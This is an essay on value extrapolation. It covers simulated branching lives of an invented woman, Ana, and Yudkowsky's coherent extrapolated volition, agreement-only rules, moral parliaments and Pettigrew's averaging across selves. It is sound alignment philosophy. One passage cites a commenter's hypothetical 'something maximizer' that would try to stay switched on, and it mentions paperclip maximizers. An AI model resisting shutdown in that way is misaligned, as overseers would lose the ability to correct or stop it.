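# When simulated lives diverge: chance and branching in the extrapolation of a person's values

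## Why one simulated life gives only one sample of a person's possible values

Value extrapolation means trying to work out what a person would value under specified changes, such as more knowledge, reflection or experience. Moral philosophers have used the idea to say what is good for someone. Some writers on artificial intelligence want to use it to guide powerful machines, so that the machines act on what people would ask for if they understood the matter better. They want this because a powerful machine that did exactly what people asked would often harm them.

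Extrapolating a person's values usually involves changing the information they have. But some values seem to come only with experience, which a sufficiently capable machine might simulate. For example, it could take a model of a woman without children, give her a child, simulate the next twenty years of her life, and check what she then cares about. A *run* is one such simulated course of a life from a fixed starting point. The problem is that runs from the same point can take a great many different courses, called *branches*.

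### From wishes to informed wishes

Taking people at their word can fail them, because they can ask for the wrong thing by mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands Fred box A has not helped him. In some sense Fred wants box B, and we hardly notice inferring this from his request because the step is so short. The step is longer if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to program an artificial mind. He would need years of education before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he had become.

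Henry Sidgwick worked on the same problem in the nineteenth century. In *Methods of Ethics*, he describes a man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because he has foreseen the bad effects but not "fore-felt" them. So perhaps the man's good is what he would desire if he both foresaw the consequences and felt their force. But some conduct changes what a man desires, so that he ends his days as a contented pig and regrets nothing, and we do not think his contentment settles what was good for him. The definition therefore has to refer to what he would desire *now* if he fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick thought this an intelligible account of a person's good, though he found it closer to common sense to say that reason also tells us to pursue it.

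The best-known modern version is Peter Railton's, in *Moral Realism* (1986). It compares an actual person, A, with A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and complete knowledge of his own constitution, history and circumstances. On Railton's account, what is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's place. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself, since A+ has no use for further information, for example, and A may badly need some. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Philosophers call such theories full-information accounts, and they call the hypothetical adviser an *idealized self*.

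Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the requirements on an idealized self grow. It first needs information about the thing desired, such as which box holds the diamond, then perhaps information about the alternatives, and then enough intelligence to take it all in. Even that may not be enough, because someone choosing between two films needs to know what effect each would have on her, and only a person who has watched them knows that. So the theorist also requires the idealized self to have experienced all the lives open to the actual one. Whether a single adviser could do this is a hard question. In one attempt at an answer, the philosopher David Sobel's amnesia model, the adviser lives the lives one after another and forgets each before starting the next.

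*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) makes a similar point with the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and does not know that there is a music festival near his flat. Zhuang argues that an observer who knew every descriptive fact could tell whether a fully informed David would send the actual David to the festival only if the observer already knew that music is good for him. David's present tastes would not settle the question either, because a person who has never listened to music may turn out to love it.

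### What a person learns only by living

The case for requiring experience rests largely on *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, by the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015). Paul starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When Mary first sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Until then she cannot know whether she will find it delightful or terrifying, so she cannot put a value on it.

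Paul holds that a woman deciding whether to have her first child is in Mary's position. Neither looking after a nephew nor hearing from other mothers will teach her what it is like to carry, bear and raise a child of her own, with the hormonal upheaval that goes with it. She may feel elation at the birth, or anger and despair. Having the child may also change what she wants. Paul says that whether she will care less about her career, or put the child's welfare above her own, depends on what having the child is like for her. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it both teaches a person something she could not have known without having it and changes what she fundamentally cares about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists parenthood, moving to a new country and facing a serious illness as examples.

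Many philosophers think Paul overstates the ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the main replies. Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence about parenthood. Sharadin points out that people, especially graduate students, already know what it is like to lose sleep and lack money. Kind thinks someone with a good enough imagination could extrapolate from babysitting to parenthood. Paul answers Harman that a person with such a background may have had her transformation earlier. This answer preserves Paul's definition but leaves open how many prospective parents it fits.

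The dispute matters less for value extrapolation than it might seem. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. You can know that looking is worthwhile without knowing what it is like. Similarly, people who want to extrapolate a woman's values need to know what she would end up caring about if she became a mother, but they don't need to feel what she would feel.

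Asking other mothers would give only a rough idea of how a woman would respond to giving birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses childbirth to illustrate an argument by Moss about this. If half of all mothers call the birth miraculous, a woman may put her own chances at a half only if she knows that she does not belong to a group with different odds. She would not know this if, for example, only a tenth of mothers who decline an epidural call the birth miraculous and she has not decided whether to have one. When an experience involves a person's whole character, she may have no idea which of her traits puts her in which group. A simulation of her would include all her traits, whether or not anyone knew which ones mattered. It could also repeat her first birth, which no experiment on the woman herself could do.

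Paul considers a similar case. A perfect duplicate of you who had the child first probably could not tell you what it is like. But if the duplicate could pass on the values that belong to "your version of the experience", Paul says, ordinary decision theory would work. Paul dismisses this as science fiction and irrelevant. It is irrelevant for real couples, but it is more or less what value extrapolation plans to do. However, the duplicate's version of the experience involved a particular child in a particular year, with particular neighbours, and she can report only on that version.

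### Coherent extrapolated volition, and three ways for a wish to be unclear

The most ambitious plan for using extrapolation is Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, a powerful AI would act on whatever humanity's wishes would agree on if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky meant it as a first step, to find out what sort of system people would want in its place. When a correspondent asked how one would extrapolate a mind, he described an ideal that the AI would only approximate. It would insert new knowledge, have the person think for a year, and see what her opinion would be after a simulated life of fifty years of growing up.

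CEV concerns a whole population, but in a December 2012 LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author argue that extrapolating humanity may require extrapolating individuals first. They draw two distinctions that are useful for the single case. The first is between an idealized agent, which has certain perfections however it got them, and an extrapolated agent, which is whatever the original person would become by undergoing certain changes. Specifying an extrapolated self therefore means naming a starting point and a process, which doesn't guarantee a single result. The second is between theories like Railton's, which state what a person's good is, and extrapolation in CEV, which is a method of finding out with reasonable accuracy what she values. Someone using such a method can tolerate some error if he knows roughly how large it is.

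Yudkowsky expected the results of extrapolation to vary, and he had three terms for the ways an extrapolated wish can be unclear. He called the terms ad hoc, but they can be useful even to readers who don't accept the rest of his theory.

*Spread* is unpredictability in which several outcomes are probable. For example, there may be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. It does not matter whether the uncertainty comes from quantum events, from fixed but unknown facts, or from a calculation too long for anyone to finish.

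*Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

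Spread and distance don't always occur together. There would be distance without spread if all of a woman's possible older selves wanted the same thing, but she could make no sense of it at thirty. The banana example has spread but hardly any distance. Yudkowsky has rules for how an AI should act when spread is large, but the first question is where the spread comes from.

### Where runs come apart

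A deterministic simulation produces the same life each time it runs on the same inputs. Runs differ because a model of a person fixes only the person and, at best, her present surroundings. Somebody has to supply the rest of the world, including the child she has not conceived and the neighbours she has not met, and the obvious way is to draw it at random from what is likely. More computing power would not supply these missing facts. Yudkowsky holds that quantum events rule out perfect prediction of people, and he says different quantum branches of Fred would probably write different AIs. Small events can also make lives diverge, and he traces his own interest in the subject to a science fiction novel.

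Simulated lives of the same person differ because of chance events, the order of experiences, the person's own choices, and the people she meets. These causes have different implications for how we should interpret the result.

Chance events in parenthood can change what a person comes to value. In one simulated run, a woman has a short labour and a baby who sleeps. In another, her baby arrives nine weeks early, she spends two months in a neonatal ward, and a long depression follows. Twenty years later, she cares most about her work in the first run and about the hospital charity she helps to manage in the second. This difference may be more than noise, even though she did nothing to cause it, because she may have learned something in the ward that she never had occasion to learn in the first run.

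The order of events can also matter, even when two runs contain the same kinds of event. Suppose a man has cancer at 32, recovers, and at 40 wins the promotion he had hoped for. In another run, the promotion comes at 32 and the cancer at 40. In the first run, he may take the job lightly because he lost his awe of careers while his own was just beginning. In the second, he may resent the eight years of late evenings he spent at work, or he may cling to the job because he is determined not to lose it to the illness. If his final values differ according to the sequence, they show *order dependence*.

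In a footnote, Railton responded to the worry that A+'s desires might be indeterminate. He suggested reaching A+ by a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire. This works if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he admitted was a big "if". Order is more likely to matter for experiences than for beliefs, because the first experience changes the person who has the second. *Familiar transformative experiences* (Randell, 2023) suggests that people's perspective and social environment can let them appreciate elements of an experience that they had missed before. If so, the man who falls ill at 40 may not learn what he would have learned at 32.

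Emigration shows the other two sources. A woman moves from Lisbon to Toronto. In one run she takes a flat among Portuguese families, and in another she rents a room across the city and speaks English all day. She had the same values in both runs when she chose, and could have defended either choice. Shemmer gives a purer example, in which a fully informed self converts to a religion when the information permits the conversion but does not require it. In another run the same self might well not convert, and neither choice would be an error. Yudkowsky adds that indecision about what kind of person to be can spread into hundreds or millions of later decisions. Indecision can also give way to a predictable choice. A man torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

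The emigrant's life can diverge even if she rents the room across the city in both runs. In one run, her landlady organises tenants and takes her along to meetings. In the other, the landlady keeps to herself, and the emigrant becomes close friends with a violin maker from the floor below. This can happen without anyone making a momentous decision, because love and friendship change people through coffees and dinners that each have little effect but add up over decades. Yudkowsky rejects leaving other people out of the simulation to get a clearer reading of her values, because a person alone in a padded cell would become someone different, and some of the forces that make people kinder are social.

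Everyday evidence for divergence is common but hard to interpret. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) observes that some people come out of a war kinder and more generous, others harsher and more callous, and others not much changed. But these people already differed before the war, so their outcomes don't show how much the same soldier would vary if he could fight the same war again.

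### A different child, or a different ranking

Some differences between runs are not conflicts of values. In one run the mother would walk into a burning house for Mateo, and in another for Inês. Two conceptions almost never produce the same child, so counting this difference as a conflict would mean finding one in nearly every pair of runs. Yet a woman with two children loves both without contradicting herself, and the difference between the runs disappears if "my child" replaces the names. The same is true of the emigrant who comes to love Toronto in one run and Halifax in another.

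These are particular attachments. General priorities can conflict, since a woman cannot consistently put her career both above and below her family. Paul's list of the things a parent may come to feel differently about includes both attachments, such as whether you will still love your cat as much, and priorities, such as whether you will value your child's welfare over your own. Railton's way of putting the question already excludes some attachments. If A+ has to say what he would want in A's circumstances, and there is no Mateo in those circumstances, then his love of Mateo gives A nothing to act on.

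The line between attachments and general priorities is not perfectly clean. A mother whose son is deaf learns to sign for his sake, makes friends among deaf people, and comes to hold firm views about what schools owe children in general. Her attachment to her son has led to a general priority. One can also object that loving a child means valuing that child and no substitute, so describing the child only by role leaves something out. Perhaps it does, but what is left out does not put one branch in conflict with another, and only a difference in general priorities is plainly a disagreement about values.

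### Ana

In this invented case, which leaves out attachments, Ana is 30 and has no children. A machine builds a model of her as she is and runs it through parenthood 100 times. At the end of each run, the simulated Ana ranks four things: family, craft, public service, and status gained by sacrificing the other three.

| Number of runs | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | family | craft | public service | status |
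| 35 | craft | public service | family | status |
| 25 | public service | family | craft | status |

Suppose the machine had stopped after one run, and that it was one of the 40. We would have concluded that Ana, once she is a mother, puts family first and craft second. She would have explained why, sincerely and probably well, with reasons from the life she had led. We could not have told from those reasons that she puts something else first in 60 of the 100 runs, or that in 35 she puts family below both craft and public service. Any other single run would have been no better, because no ranking has a majority. Two runs drawn at random, with replacement, would give different rankings about 65% of the time.

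We also couldn't have told from one run what made the difference, because everything that happened to Ana came before her final ranking and we would have no other life to compare with hers. With 100 runs, we can check whether the Anas who put craft first tended to have easy births, or made a certain sort of friend early on.

A single run also makes every part of the ranking look equally reliable. Someone who saw only one of the 40 would have learned that family ranked above craft and craft above status, but not which of those judgements was more reliable. Across all 100 runs, family beats craft in 65, while craft beats status in every run and status always comes last.

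## The view that only agreement between branches should guide action

Status ranks last in all 100 of Ana's runs, and that is the only result they share. One response is to act only on that result and leave the rest of her life to her. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on CEV makes the fullest case for this kind of rule. He was writing about humanity as a whole, and some of his reasons don't apply to one person, but he also expected individuals to be unpredictable and wanted the rule to allow for that.

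Yudkowsky's example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer, shows the appeal of this view. After years of study, different branches of Fred might write different AIs. But Yudkowsky says that even a Fred who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system would not want anyone to make an AI that tiled the solar system with paperclips. Presumably none of the educated Freds would want it either. The branches would agree that a great many AIs should not be built, even though they disagree about which one to build.

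### The rule in the 2004 paper

The machine starts by working out the range of things people might come to want and how probable each is, rather than treating the most likely one as the answer. Since perfect prediction is impossible, Yudkowsky thinks the machine can at best predict general features of the outcome. It could not predict that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane in five years, but it could be fairly sure that, wherever you get your hair cut, you will not want the barber to rob you.

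It then checks how strongly the wishes agree. Yudkowsky defines coherence for a population, as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes on an issue, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they feel it and how settled their philosophies are. A minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

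The machine needs little agreement to keep people out of a narrow slice of their possible futures, but a lot to steer them into one. Spread, muddle and distance all weaken a wish for something to be done much faster than a wish for something to be prevented. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

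The asymmetry is reasonable in this case, though it would seem odd to someone who simply multiplied values by probabilities, since 80 per cent of a huge value is still huge. The 80 per cent comes from a long extrapolation that may have gone wrong somewhere, and nobody alive can check it by looking at the reasons. People who spare the cheesecakes can also still eat them later if the prediction turns out to be right, but people who have rearranged their lives around cheesecake can't get those years back. Yudkowsky gives no formula for how fast either kind of wish should weaken, so a designer would have to supply one.

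Where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the machine leaves their options open and waits. If spread and muddle make the whole picture too chaotic, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails visibly and does no harm. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense. He would let the machine try another plausible definition of "want" before giving up, but only within a small search. In his own sketch, the machine varies how far it extrapolates and tries two orders of evaluation, then stops if neither produces agreement.

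### Luck, and the part Yudkowsky took back

None of this removes luck from the result, and Yudkowsky did not expect it to. He says that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change humanity's destiny, and so might the random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. Depending on the seed, you could end up as ruler of Australia. He offers to pick the seeds by rolling thirteen dice. If there are several stable end points, each the best by its own standard, he will accept any that is a nice place to live.

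This is in slight tension with a rule that forbids the machine to guess. The two are compatible if the rule limits what the machine deliberately does to people, and luck only determines which of several acceptable futures they get. But somebody has to decide which futures are acceptable, and Ana's branches would presumably disagree about that too.

Yudkowsky withdrew part of the rule in the same paper. Two days into writing, he decided that he had been confusing CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a pleasant world to live in. The sliding scale, on which more agreement brings more influence, belonged to the pleasant world. In a starting procedure it would create too much inertia, because people would need an unrealistic degree of agreement to move far from the programmers' first attempt. A rule that requires compromise is also nearly impossible to get rid of if people have to compromise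 on how to get rid of it. So he made the scale an optional part of the starting procedure, allowed only if it did not obstruct the move to a better one.

The same trouble could arise for one person. Suppose that 70 of the Anas, after living their lives, thought the machine should give the most weight to runs that included some hardship. If changing the method required near-unanimity, the machine would keep weighting the runs in a way that most of the Anas rejected.

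The withdrawal applies to the sliding scale but leaves much else in place. In the questions and answers at the end of the paper, the machine still computes the spread, leaves options open where wishes don't converge, and must not force a confident answer from a method that has failed to give one.

### Later versions

In 2008 a critic objected that the order in which people hear arguments, and even their mood at the time, could change the outcome of an extrapolation. Yudkowsky answered that an AI should act only where there is coherence. He explained that "coherent" in the name CEV describes the part of an extrapolated wish that the machine acts on, and that the whole wish need not be coherent. Where there are several attractors, meaning end states that many runs settle into, he wanted the AI to keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them itself.

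Yudkowsky (2008) gave a moral reason for this restraint the same month in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. He wrote that a person may campaign for a value that most of humanity would reject even if fully informed, but should not build an AI that enforces it on everyone else.

That reason does not apply to Ana. She will live at most one of these lives, so her branches, unlike fellow citizens, don't have to live under one another's rules. The case for agreement in a single person rests on two other reasons. If she reaches the same judgement however her life goes, then a short labour or a talkative landlady can't have produced it, and it more likely reflects something in her as she is now. And where her lives lead to different judgements, a machine that favoured one of them would be deciding what sort of person she becomes, which seems to be her decision to make.

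A prediction about Ana also can't benefit from averaging over many people. Yudkowsky thought a machine might predict some wishes of a whole planet far more reliably than those of any individual. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78 and 82 per cent of people in favour of a proposition. This is plausible because chance differences between people largely cancel out. If each of a million people independently had an 80 per cent chance of favouring a plan, the share in favour would rarely be more than a tenth of a percentage point away from 80. But one person with an 80 per cent chance of favouring it would still oppose it one time in five, however much computing the machine did.

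*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a later restatement of CEV from Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. It no longer treats CEV as a task for anyone's first powerful AI, because CEV is too hard to get right, but it keeps the same basic rule. If nearly everyone wants not to be turned into paperclips, while people keep disagreeing about the best pizza toppings, the AI should prevent that and leave the choice of toppings alone.

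The 2004 paper allowed "humanity doesn't want anything" as a possible finding. Arbital's restatement treats that result as a sign that the designers have probably picked a silly definition of a wish, since people surely don't want to be paperclips. But it also warns them against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

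Arbital also goes beyond agreement when no option suits everyone. In its example, two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. It suggests looking for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, it suggests bringing something that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, perhaps tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. This is sensible, but deciding by coin toss is no longer acting on what the two people agree about.

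### What the machine would do for Ana

The strictest form of the rule ranks one option above another only if every run does. In Ana's case, the runs all rank each of the other three options above status, but they agree on nothing else. The machine would not help to arrange a life in which she gave up the other three for status, and it might warn her if she were drifting into one. It would not favour any of the three over the others, but would try to keep them all within reach, for example by reminding her, before she sells her tools to make room for a cot, that she may want them back.

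Yudkowsky asked for strong agreement, not unanimity, so a designer might relax the standard. If agreement in 75 of the 100 runs were enough, the machine would also rank craft above public service. If 65 were enough, it would add family above craft. Together, these rankings imply that family ranks above public service, which 60 of the 100 Anas deny. So the threshold has to stay fairly high, at least for her, or the machine will draw conclusions that most of the Anas reject.

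The weight on "no" could help her in a way the table doesn't show. Suppose in 15 runs Ana gave up the lease on her workshop during the baby's first year and bitterly regretted it. Fifteen runs are far too few to justify steering her towards craft, but they might well be enough to justify cautioning her before she signs.

### Whether agreement is enough to go on

Ana probably knew at 30 that she did not want to trade everything else for status. If each run lasted twenty years, the machine has simulated two thousand years of her life and produced a conclusion she could have stated beforehand.

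Different runs may agree only about means. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* imagines a "something maximizer", a device that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object it receives. It becomes a paperclip maximizer if it is given a paperclip, and an identical device given a pencil maximizes pencils. Both would try to stay switched on, but before a device receives an object, there is no fact about what its final goal would be. The commenter suspects that human minds have blank spaces of this kind, which experience fills in more or less permanently. If so, most Anas would want good health and some money in the bank, but they may not agree on what to use them for.

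Defenders of the rule can answer that they never wanted much more. Yudkowsky hoped CEV would give humanity "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work for it. Arbital points out that you can at least give starving people pizza with a topping they currently like, and that anyone whose philosophy doesn't count this as help has misunderstood helping. Ana's runs would also agree on more than a ranking of four options can show. Probably every simulated Ana would want the real one to survive the birth and keep her eyesight.

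This is a good answer as long as the machine can wait, but some options disappear if nobody acts. If the machine leaves the decision about children to Ana and she is still undecided at 45, the result will in practice be no children, even though the machine never favoured that. She could freeze her eggs at 30, but that is expensive and unpleasant, and in some branches she might think it a waste. A rule that acts only on agreement needs an additional rule for cases like this, where doing nothing also picks a branch.

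### How finely to describe the options

How much the runs agree depends on how we describe the options. If we lump Ana's first three options together as "something better than status", all 100 runs put it first. If we divide craft into furniture, violins and boats, even the 35 runs that put craft first may disagree. A designer could therefore choose broad labels to make the machine active or narrow ones to keep it idle.

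The best reply is to compare the runs on the particular act. When deciding whether to buy Ana a lathe, the machine should check how the Ana in each run would feel about having one, because they could all want something better than status and still disagree about the lathe.

Yudkowsky's talk of narrow slices also helps, because it ties the agreement an act needs to how much the act rules out. Steering Ana into furniture-making rules out nearly every other life she might lead, while keeping her from one ruinous contract rules out very few. Rewording "do this" as "don't do anything else" should not lower the agreement needed, because the reworded version rules out just as much.

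This requires a way to measure how wide a slice is, though, and Yudkowsky doesn't give one. Choosing not to have children removes one option if we count decisions, but an enormous number if we count the lives that could follow. Without a fixed measure, the machine can't determine how much agreement it needs.

### Whether the rule protects things as they are

A machine that gives more weight to "no" than to "yes" would not necessarily preserve the present, because a "no" can apply to something already happening. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate far enough to learn which of our ordinary practices later generations will regard as crimes. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He says that if we would predictably scream about a practice later, the rules should change now. He also has a low opinion of the present arrangement, in which people age and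 die.

The rule still favours removing evils over supplying goods. People protest at an injury, but a woman who never takes up the violin does not usually complain about it at 50. Suppose Ana takes up the violin in only four of her 100 runs, and it becomes the best thing in all four of those lives. The machine would find no regret about it in the other 96, and four runs are too few to support a "do this". The machine could at least tell her about the violin, but anything stronger would need a different rule. Yudkowsky demoted his own sliding scale because of its inertia, which suggests that he saw some of this difficulty too.

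### Whether more extrapolation brings more agreement

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to help people agree. Many disputes rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, so people who knew more and thought faster would disagree less. He was less sure about the effect of wishing to be a better person, which he thought could make someone's future either more predictable or less.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks instead that agreement generally becomes harder the more we extrapolate. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a LessWrong post, he compares a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a strong Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their ideologies are almost no guide to how they treat people from day to day, since any of them may be rude or kind. Ideology is a better guide to how they vote and which charities they support. It is the best guide to what each would do with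 complete power to redesign the universe, and almost every one of their paradises would be hell for the others. Armstrong argues that extrapolation moves people from everyday questions towards questions like this last one. He would rather find humanity's coherent wishes first and extrapolate those.

One reply in the discussion is that he has the wrong sort of extrapolation in mind. Telling a fundamentalist that God does not exist, and then modelling him as he screams at the machine, would indeed produce little agreement. The machine should instead model what the fundamentalist would choose in concrete situations he might live through, if he shared the machine's predictions. His ideals would then matter only where they affected those situations. Asked whether this had always been the plan, the commenter admitted to not having formulated the issue explicitly before.

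This is a fair reply for the Marxist and the libertarian. It works less well for Ana, because concrete lived situations are what made her runs diverge. Some Anas turned towards their families and others towards their workshops, with no ideology involved. Armstrong's remedy doesn't help her either, because however coherent she makes her wishes at 30, the runs will still diverge afterwards.

When runs agree, the simulation itself may be the cause. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to Death*, imagines a process that leads from ten trillion moral starting points to only a thousand end points, and calls it clearly flawed because the process would shape the result more than people's initial values would. Another commenter asks why that is a flaw. Convergence need not be a flaw if people are learning facts. Everyone who looks in Fred's two boxes will end up believing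 that the diamond is in box B, whatever they believed before.

But suppose Ana's designers had given every run the same wise friend, who thinks poorly of status and says so for twenty years. All 100 Anas might then put status last because of the friend's influence. To test this, the designers could run Ana again without the friend. They could also put the friend into the simulated lives of very ambitious people and see whether those people end up putting status last too.

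## The view that the branches should be combined by vote, bargain or average

A machine that acts only where all 100 Anas agree can do very little. A bolder designer would combine what each of them asks for into one answer.

### Too many voices

This idea arose as a reply to an objection. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that theories like Railton's are unworkable, partly because a person's outlook changes over time, and so would that of her fully informed counterpart. She would have a different idealized self for each remaining day of her life, and these selves might give conflicting advice. This "too many voices" objection concerned different times in a single life. Branches make the problem worse, because every course the life could take adds its own series of voices.

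crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the LessWrong post that distinguished idealized agents from extrapolated ones, consider several ways out. A theorist could listen to just one of the selves, but any choice of which one looks arbitrary. She could claim that they would all agree, which seems unlikely and would need an argument. Or she could combine their views, and then she has to say how to trade one off against another. The post takes this last route. It proposes simulating many versions of a person, from various starting times and along different paths of development, and appointing some of them to a parliament where they vote and make trades.

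Yudkowsky commented under the post that this problem had been on the to-do list for CEV from the beginning, and that a parliament was the best model anyone had offered. He denied that there could be too many voices, saying that the only limit was the number the available hardware could model.

Two selves who disagree are enough to raise Sobel's problem. After 10,000 runs we would know more precisely what share of Anas put family first, but we still wouldn't know what to do about the others.

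### Bostrom's parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the parliament for a different purpose, to help people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In his 2009 blog post *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. He called this a kind of metaphor that seemed roughly right but was probably not exactly correct.

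Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the details in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to the view that pigs matter but clams hardly do, 10 per cent to the view that all animals matter, and 20 per cent to a flat prohibition on pork. She would order the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible (50 per cent). Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which is the first choice of few delegates but which none strongly opposes.

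They expect this because of the voting rule, which they call proportional chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Before the vote, the delegates can make deals or propose new options. A party with 60 per cent of the seats, which could ignore the others under ordinary majority voting, would still lose 40 per cent of the time, so it has a reason to offer them something they can accept.

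A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost nobody wanted. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, but then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice, but because the delegates are imaginary, the theory can assume that they don't.

### Ana's parliament

Suppose each of the 100 Anas has a seat. We can leave out status, since they all rank it last. If everyone votes for her first choice, family wins with 40 votes, against 35 for craft and 25 for public service.

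As with the agreement rule, the result depends on how finely we describe the options. If half of the family Anas voted for "a second child" and half for "looking after my parents", craft would win with 35. Newberry and Ord raise the same difficulty about following one's most probable moral theory. If someone is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but divides that equally between ten varieties, each gets only 9 per cent, and she would have to follow egoism if she gave it the other 10 per cent.

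Voting on two options at a time is no better. Family beats craft by 65 to 35, craft beats public service by 75 to 25, and public service beats family by 60 to 40. This is a Condorcet cycle: whichever option Ana has, most of her branches would prefer another. Whoever sets the agenda therefore controls the result. If the parliament first votes on family against craft, family wins and then loses to public service. If it starts with craft against public service, craft wins and then loses to family. Newberry and Ord count such cycles as a major defect of their approach. Settling every decision of a lifetime in one session would prevent inconsistent sequences of choices, but they think hardly anyone could work out what such a session would decide, though a powerful machine might manage it better than Kira.

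Rankings also leave out how much the Anas care. Suppose they score the options as follows.

| Group | Family | Craft | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 family Anas | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 35 craft Anas | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 25 public-service Anas | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Each Ana gives 10 to her favourite of the three lives and 0 to her least favourite. We find her number for the remaining life by offering her gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A family Ana gives craft 6 because she would be equally content with a life of craft for certain or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of family and a 40 per cent chance of public service.

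A lottery weighted by group size gives a family Ana a 40 per cent chance of an outcome she scores at 10 and a 35 per cent chance of one she scores at 6, so it is worth 4 + 2.1 = 6.1 to her. It is worth 4.5 to a craft Ana and 3.7 to a public-service Ana.

No other set of odds would be better for all three groups. Multiplying the craft Anas' scores by 0.71 and the public-service Anas' scores by 1.02 makes the three rows add up to about 13.1 for every option. Every mixture of the options therefore has that total too, so any change in the odds that helps one group must hurt another.

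The same holds if Ana divides her time instead of drawing lots, as long as the scores are linear, meaning that half a life of craft is worth half as much as a whole one. If she gave 40 per cent of her time to family, 35 per cent to craft and 25 per cent to public service, the three groups would again get 6.1, 4.5 and 3.7. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a similar way of dividing donations, in which each charity's share matches the donor's confidence in the moral theories that recommend it. They say philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

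So with only these options, there is no deal that all the delegates would accept. They vote for their first choices, and family wins under Newberry and Ord's procedure. The craft and public-service delegates thought there was a 60 per cent chance that one of their options would win, but there was none. If they had known this, the craft delegates could have voted for public service, which they score at 4, to keep out family, which they score at 0. The family delegates would then have offered to support craft, the public-service delegates would have offered to support family, and the bargaining would have gone round the cycle. Deceiving the delegates prevents this cycling, but it also determines which option wins.

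The parliament does better when there are more options. Suppose Ana could teach joinery to teenagers in care and have the school holidays free. The family Anas score this job at 6.5, the craft Anas at 5 and the public-service Anas at 4.5. Every delegate prefers it to the lottery, so they have good reason to agree on it. They don't need to know whether a craft Ana cares more about craft than a family Ana cares about family, because each delegate only compares the job with the lottery by her own standards.

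Bundling decisions helps for the same reason. If the parliament decides on the workshop lease and Ana's evenings together, the craft delegates can give up the evenings to keep the lease.

### Adding up how much each self cares

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) averages the values of a person's different selves. He had been trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and he knew that becoming a parent might change what he valued. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of the values these selves give it, and the person should choose the option with the highest expected value. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he applies the same approach to emigration.

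He averages values but not beliefs. When one person decides for a group, the other members have no complaint if she relies on her own beliefs, provided she has taken their evidence into account, because they all want to get the facts right. They do have a complaint if she relies only on her own values. So if the craft Anas think a furniture workshop would cover its costs and the family Anas doubt it, the machine should study the furniture trade rather than average their beliefs.

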